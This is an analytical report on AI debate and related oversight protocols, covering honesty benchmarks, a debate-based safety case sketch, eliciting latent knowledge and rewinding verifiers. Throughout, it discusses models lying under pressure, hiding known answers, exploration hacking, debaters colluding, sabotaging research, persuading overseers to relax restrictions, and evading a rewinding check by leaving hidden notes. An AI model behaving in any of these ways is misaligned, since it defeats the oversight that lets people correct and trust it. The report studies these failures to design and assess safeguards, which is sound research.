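Averaged over the five situations, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. This average does not estimate how often Claude lies in ordinary use. For instance, the harmful requests include only questions that the model got wrong under pressure, so the model's score on them starts at zero.

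The figure is a baseline for comparing remedies. The best remedy was to train the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the tests. In one example, a model is told to play down serious faults in people's cars and learns to admit this when asked. This training raised the average to 52%, and a prompt that encouraged honesty brought it to 65%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies by showing a model its own transcript and asking whether it contained anything false. Given one lie and one honest answer, the model gave the lie the higher score 82% of the time. Honesty training raised this to 88%. Models trained to lie about a subject often still recognised the lie in another context. Methods that adjusted the network's internal activity or read truth and falsehood from it did worse than asking the model.

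### Objections to the tests

All of these methods infer belief from behaviour in another context. If a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, a test like MASK will count it as sincerely mistaken, even if it is hiding something in both conversations. Wang and colleagues could rule this out in some of their situations because they had planted the knowledge themselves, but a developer testing a new model doesn't have that advantage.

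The model may also not have a single belief about the answer. A model that solves a problem with the password and fails without it might know the answer and conceal it, or it might have different beliefs in the two contexts. To test this, Wang and colleagues had the model without the password continue the conversation as the user. It objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, which suggests that it knew, but it also objected to 40% of the correct ones.

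They define a lie as a statement that the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. If someone asks a model to name the capital of France incorrectly and it says "Toronto", that counts as a lie, though nobody would take it as an assertion. The model also doesn't have to be aware of the falsehood at the time. The prover in the sum-check example was sincere when it sent X + 1 by mistake, but by this definition it lied if it would reliably give 3X when asked elsewhere.

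Wang and colleagues chose the definition because it covers the false statements that one could in principle catch using the model itself, without anyone who knows more than it does. This makes sense for supervising very capable systems. But a low honesty rate doesn't necessarily indicate insincerity in the ordinary sense, because confusion and role-play can also lower it.

Carro and colleagues used their test of belief on the debaters, then had them argue both sides before a weaker judge. The models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it gave higher ratings to the ones that went against the debater's belief, particularly for clarity and relevance.

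Carro and colleagues take the win rates as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But language models often share opinions, so the judge may already favour the side a debater believes, and that side would then win more often even if sincerity made no difference. The questions also had no agreed answers, so a win doesn't show that the judge was right. And the models weren't trained to debate; training could change how well they argue against their own views.

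### Sincerity outside the debate

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one network plays both Alice and Bob. At least when the judge was weak, the network learned to invent quotations as Bob. A developer who used Alice's answers would be using that same network. Whether this affects how it talks to users depends on how much a habit learned in one role carries over to others.

Some evidence suggests that such habits spread. Wang and colleagues trained a model on examples of honesty, trying to give it a separate persona that would speak only the truth. The ordinary assistant became more honest too, but the persona still lied sometimes. Kenton and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models that had learned to exploit their rewards went on to misbehave more widely. These results could point either way for debate, which trains Bob to attack correct solutions but also kept Alice from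 learning to fool the judge.

Existing methods could test this. A researcher would give a model questions like those in MASK, with no judge or opponent present, before and after training it to win debates, and do the same with a copy trained on the right answers. If the debater's answers moved further from its beliefs than the copy's did, debate training would be the likely cause. The researcher would need to ask for the model's beliefs again after training, because training can change them too.

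Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work. A limited search found no study that measured whether training a model to win debates changes how sincere it is outside debates.

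## What does the safety argument for debate assume about honesty?

If nobody has measured whether debate training makes a model sincere, a developer who wants to rely on debate needs an argument that doesn't depend on sincerity. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), who work with Irving at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), try to supply one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think the argument is strong with current techniques.

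### A researcher in a sealed datacentre

In their scenario, an AI company has a language model do research for it, on questions that would take a person one to three working weeks. The model works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The company has trained it through debate, and has to defend four claims:

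1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly larger fraction ε, because training continues.
4. A model with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues call the model "honest" if it meets the second claim, and define honesty as "outputting correct answers". This definition matches neither of the meanings used in this report. By their definition, the system that mistakes a bird for a plane and sincerely says "plane" is dishonest, and a system can be honest if it says "bird" without believing that the object is a bird. In a research agenda that UK AISI also published in 2025, the team acknowledges that "debate targets correctness, rather than honesty" and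 lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem. They also warn that an AI researcher "could be honest but wrong", which is impossible under the definition in the sketch.

Debate is meant for cases where nobody can check the model's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the answers with the output of a procedure M, as in doubly-efficient debate. Their M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges decide every line of debate, whereas a real debate follows only one line.

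The second claim then requires that, at equilibrium, the model give the same answers as M, or as a slightly perturbed version of M, and that those answers mostly be true. Theorems about debate can support the first requirement but cannot establish the second, which is a hypothesis about people and arguments.

### How many errors are too many?

The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to do serious harm. Suppose the model takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. An average run would contain two bad actions. If they occurred at random, fewer than one run in 10,000 would contain ten or more.

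But a model sabotaging the research won't err at random. Over 100 runs of 200 actions each, an error rate of 1% allows 200 bad actions out of 20,000, enough to fill an entire run. The agenda recognises this problem. Learning theory usually treats failures as random, but in the worst case the model can choose when to fail.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible. They rely on frequent retraining and on resetting the datacentre to stop the model from saving up its errors. Retraining can correct a burst of bad actions only if debate shows that they are bad, and the errors that remain after training are likely to be the ones that debate fails to reveal.

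### From a theorem to a training run

A typical theorem about debate shows that an Alice who plays the honest strategy does well against every Bob, and that an Alice who is often wrong does worse against a good enough Bob. Developers want to use this to predict that rewarding wins in training will produce an Alice who is nearly always right. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the literature has ignored how a model learns to give the right answers.

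Buhl and colleagues address the question by dividing their first claim into three. First, models of practical size that play close to equilibrium must exist. Second, training must have settled, so that small changes to either debater no longer help it. Third, the point where it settled must be close to an equilibrium of the whole game, so that no change to either debater, however large, would help it much. A proof can establish that suitable models exist, and a flat reward curve is evidence that training has settled, but the third claim is much harder to support.

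Suppose Alice keeps giving a wrong answer to a certain kind of question. Bob wins 20% of the time with a vague objection, but would win 90% of the time if he explained her mistake exactly. Reinforcement learning strengthens the replies that a model tries and gets rewarded for. If Bob never tries the explanation, his win rate stays at 20%, the reward curve flattens, and Alice keeps giving the wrong answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob has a better strategy that training hasn't found.

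Bob may never try the explanation because it is hard to find, or because he is deliberately avoiding it so that training won't reinforce it, a behavior called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, but they don't know how to get this evidence. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. In the example, his win rate would jump to 90%, showing that the debaters had not been at equilibrium. The test works only if the extra training gets Bob to try the explanation.

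Theory offers little help so far. Buhl and colleagues point out that a computer can quickly solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and according to the agenda, learning theory can guarantee a near-optimal result only for convex problems, roughly those where training can't get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

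One commenter on the version that UK AISI posted online argued that getting exploration guarantees is most of the difficulty of making AI safe. For example, a model might have learned a password of 20 random letters that developers could check. There are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, so a model that avoids revealing the password will never type it by chance and be rewarded for it. A method that guaranteed full exploration would still have to extract the password, which the commenter thought almost as hard as extracting everything the model has learned. This objection is strong against a guarantee for every possible model but weaker against the sketch, which assumes a model only slightly more capable than people. The commenter also agreed that developers could probably handle some cases at some levels of capability.

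The prediction also requires that people are usually right about the questions that reach them, including those where their errors all go in the same direction, and that the model standing in for them during training imitates them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. If the judge rewards wrong answers, more thorough exploration may only make debaters better at giving them.

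### Why belief might not matter

The argument for not requiring truthful speakers starts from soundness, which protects a verifier whatever the prover believes or wants. Buhl and colleagues hope for something similar in training. They have to show only that the reward favours correct answers and that the model earns close to the most reward it could. They don't have to detect "scheming" or define it, which they consider hard to do formally. A model that disbelieved its own correct answers would then be as useful for research as one that believed them.

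A well-informed model that usually answers correctly must also usually be sincere. If a model's answer differs from its belief, at least one of the two is wrong. So the share of its answers that are insincere can't exceed the share of its answers that are wrong plus the share of its beliefs that are wrong. If a model answers wrongly 1% of the time and has false beliefs on 5% of the questions, at most 6% of its answers are insincere. For a model with false beliefs on 40% of the questions, the limit is 41%, which provides little assurance. The agenda is therefore roughly right to suggest that honesty is necessary for correctness when the model is well-informed, although this doesn't hold for every individual answer.

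However, soundness protects a judge who watches the debate, whichever Alice takes part. A user who skips the debate and takes Alice's answer is relying on the particular Alice that training produced, and predicting how she will answer depends on the assumptions about equilibrium, exploration and human input.

### Knowledge without an argument

Even if those assumptions hold, a model may know things that it can't argue for. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from many examples. Debate checks reasoning, so it may miss what a model knows from examples. For instance, a model that has learned two languages from separate collections of text, without ever seeing a translation, may translate a sentence correctly but have no argument for its choice of words that a judge could follow.

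Buhl and colleagues accept that this reduces the range of questions that debate can answer. It may also slow training, because the debaters have to turn what they know from examples into deductive arguments. They worry more about false claims that have convincing arguments. Suppose Alice says that a new program is better because it is faster and anything faster is better. In the first subclaim, "faster" means finishing sooner, and in the second it means finishing sooner without losing accuracy. Both subclaims are true, but they don't show that the program is better if it loses accuracy. A judge who sees only one subclaim won't notice that the meaning has changed.

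Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy for this. The organisers save a copy of Alice when she makes a statement, and Bob can later ask the copy what she meant. The copy doesn't know which subclaim the debate moved on to, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind for their safety case. It doesn't include cross-examination, though they hope a later protocol can combine the two.

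In the discussion of the online version, a member of the team used physics to explain why missing some truths might be tolerable. Newton's theory is wrong, but physicists know how far they have tested it, and they began to see its limits long before anyone had a replacement. If AI systems knew a better theory that people couldn't follow, a debate might still establish that a question lies outside the tested range of the old one. The developers would then get no answer rather than a wrong one. He added that this is acceptable only if they can do without the better theory, and they might not be able to if they are competing with other AI systems.

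### Papers with nothing false in them

Before anyone uses the model's paper, a copy of the model trained as a checker debates questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. The paper must pass every time. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues admit that these debates might miss "true but subtly misleading claims". Debating each action the model takes while preparing the paper would help somewhat, but might still miss a series of small errors that do harm only in combination.

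Barnes and Christiano had tried to deal with misleading implications by letting debaters dispute whether the claims made in a round, taken together, favour one answer over the other. This helps only when the misleading impression affects the verdict, which it didn't in the radio mast example.

For cases like this, the agenda proposes "unexploitable search", which would make a model choose at random among acceptable solutions. The prover that worked for one of the mast owners would always pick one of the four frequency plans that favour its employer, but a random choice among all 24 would produce one of those four only a sixth of the time. Choosing at random is easy with 24 plans, but nobody can list all the acceptable research papers, so finding a suitable method for them is another open problem.

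*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* treats honesty as a guarantee about the claim being assessed, and safety as a property of the whole interaction. The objection that honesty does not ensure safety applies equally to the honest prover and the truthful speaker, since a truthful speaker can also mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

### Questions that nobody debated

A model trained to answer correctly in debates might behave differently elsewhere. Buhl and colleagues address this by keeping its answers and actions subject to debate while it is in use, and by having the developers keep retraining it with the same reward. They also limit the model to technical questions about AI research that don't call for value judgements.

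The agenda also suggests that people could prevent many kinds of harm by asking an honest system whether a proposed action might be harmful. That question may well involve value judgements, and a low error rate on technical questions doesn't show that the model will answer it correctly. A truthful speaker would at least tell people what it believed.

The strategy also stops working where one mistake could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues hope that developers could debate several candidate actions before the model takes any of them, but are far from confident about this. They also leave open how much honest answers contribute to safe behaviour in general.

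When commenters raised similar doubts, one of the authors agreed that the claim about low stakes was the weakest part of the sketch. The model might persuade people to relax the restrictions, or interfere with its own retraining. The author was also "pretty unsure" whether debaters would learn to tell the truth rather than manipulate the judge. The hope is that narrowing a debate to one subclaim makes manipulation harder, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency instead of burying it among many claims. On collusion, the author replied that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up reward, so an exploration guarantee should expose it.

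### A diamond and a camera

The case for wanting a truthful speaker is clearest when people can't see what the model knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

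If the system correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because there is a picture of one in front of it, then in some sense it knows about the picture. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system knows. They can train it only on cases where people are sure what happened. This training could produce two very different reporters. The direct translator puts the system's understanding into human terms, while the human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

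| Event | Camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

Suppose the developers train on 1,000 videos like those in the first two rows. Both reporters answer every question correctly, so the training results don't distinguish them. But if people mislabel ten of the videos, the simulator copies their mistakes and matches all 1,000 labels while the translator matches 990, so training would favour the simulator.

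In doubly-efficient debate, the honest strategy is closer to the simulator's than to the translator's. When Alice reported a probability of 0.8 that an invalid statistical test was valid, she was predicting what people would say. But debate can change what people would say. If the protocol lets Bob tell the judge that the shadows in the video never move, and the judge can check this, a person who has heard the debate will conclude that the diamond is gone, so the simulator and the translator will give the same answer.

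They can still differ when the model has no argument that a person could follow. Barnes made this point in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, about a protocol that doesn't yet exist but could recognise when the debaters would be able to find a flaw. She wrote that even this "wouldn't get us to full ELK" (eliciting latent knowledge), because models might still know things for which they have no such argument.

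Eliciting latent knowledge also requires more than a truthful speaker, who may stay silent. Barnes and Christiano wanted models to "honestly tell us everything they know". In their more precise version, a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also report those consequences. If the model knows that people would object to them, its report lets a supervisor stop the plan. Christiano and colleagues presented this goal as an open problem and described how each of their proposed training methods could fail. Their argument shows that correct answers in training don't guarantee a truthful speaker.

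### Answers and reasons

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets a goal that goes beyond correct answers. In what they call amplified oversight, a person's feedback on a single output of an AI system should be as good as if the person understood all the reasons the system produced that output and could reflect on the decision without limit. Debate is their main example of how to approach this goal.

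A model's reasons matter because a correct answer can serve a bad purpose. Suppose the model in the datacentre is asked for the fastest way to store data. Two methods are equally fast, and the model recommends one of them because it contains a security hole. The answer would win a debate about speed, but a person who understood the model's reasons would reject it.

The person doesn't need a truthful speaker to learn those reasons. Alice might conceal why she recommended the method, but Bob could reveal the hole because he expects that to win him the debate. Amplified oversight requires the relevant facts to reach the judge, and a debater's beliefs matter only as facts that someone might bring out. As with other omitted facts, this works only if Bob knows about the hole and the question gives him a reason to mention it.

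### Does one debater have to be truthful?

*How to Avoid Debate* lists three assumptions behind debate: that the two AI models have proper incentives, that they have equal abilities, and that "one of them is truthful". The paper traces the third assumption to Irving and colleagues' premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and explains it as one model having an incentive to be truthful. Taken literally, though, the assumption would mean that debate depends on having a truthful speaker to begin with. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit, calling a debater truthful if it "is guaranteed to argue for the correct answer".

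Neither explanation mentions belief. Bob is "truthful" in this sense if he argues against Alice's false claim as the protocol prescribes, even if he privately agrees with it. If he sincerely accepts her claim and raises no objection, he is a truthful speaker but not "truthful" in this sense.

The safety argument does make this assumption in the sense they intend. The soundness condition for doubly-efficient debate applies when Bob runs his prescribed program. If Bob helps Alice instead, the theorem guarantees nothing. Irving and colleagues hoped that zero-sum rewards would provide an honest opponent, and the safety case sketch depends on training to produce one. There is little evidence that training does so, so it makes sense to look for protocols that don't need an honest opponent.

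### One prover and a saved game

Most of the single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* require a computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the human answers never changes its output. Suppose a computation uses 1,000 answers and ε is 5%. Any list of answers that leads to the wrong output must contain more than 50 wrong ones. A verifier who picks 60 answers at random from such a list and asks people to check them has at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake.

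The prover must first commit to one list. Otherwise a cheating prover could claim the wrong output and then give correct answers to whichever 60 questions the verifier picked. Sending the whole list would prevent this, but the verifier might not have time to read it. *How to Avoid Debate* uses checksums or cryptography to commit the prover to its list.

Guan and colleagues use the fact that a developer controls the machine on which the model runs:

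1. The prover works out the list, in a special encoding, and keeps it.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state, like a player saving a game.
3. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another.
4. From a small number of entries, the verifier checks that the list leads to the claimed output and that a random sample of the answers is correct.

After each restoration, the prover has no record of the earlier questions, so its replies can't depend on them, just as if it were reading from a fixed list. In Schnorr's protocol, only a hypothetical extractor could rewind Alice, but here the verifier actually rewinds the model.

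A cheat succeeds in one run of the protocol with probability at most 1/3, even with unlimited computing power, and repeating the protocol lowers that probability. In an experiment modelled on Irving and colleagues' debates about handwritten digits, the verifier needed about 76 answers from the digit classifier, even for a computation that would have used 67 million. After a one-time set-up, checking the largest computation took an eighth of the time needed to run it. These computations were designed to be robust and the answers came from a small neural network, so the experiment doesn't show that human judgements about research would be robust enough.

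The method assumes that rewinding erases the model's memory of earlier questions. The guarantee fails if the model can leave itself a note in storage that the verifier doesn't restore. *How to Avoid Debate* avoids rewinding, but its fastest protocols are sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power. It also gives a protocol that works when the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial. A database can be converted into that form, but there is no known way to convert human judgement.

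If training goes wrong and the second debater, Bob, holds back, a debate can let a false claim through. A single prover that holds back only fails to prove something true, as long as the verifier carries out the check. Single-prover protocols therefore don't need an exploration guarantee to keep false claims out, though they may need one to be useful.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that single-prover protocols, like doubly-efficient debate, treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If everyone who watches the vault's video would say the diamond is there, an honest prover can prove that the answer is "yes", even if it knows about the picture in front of the camera.
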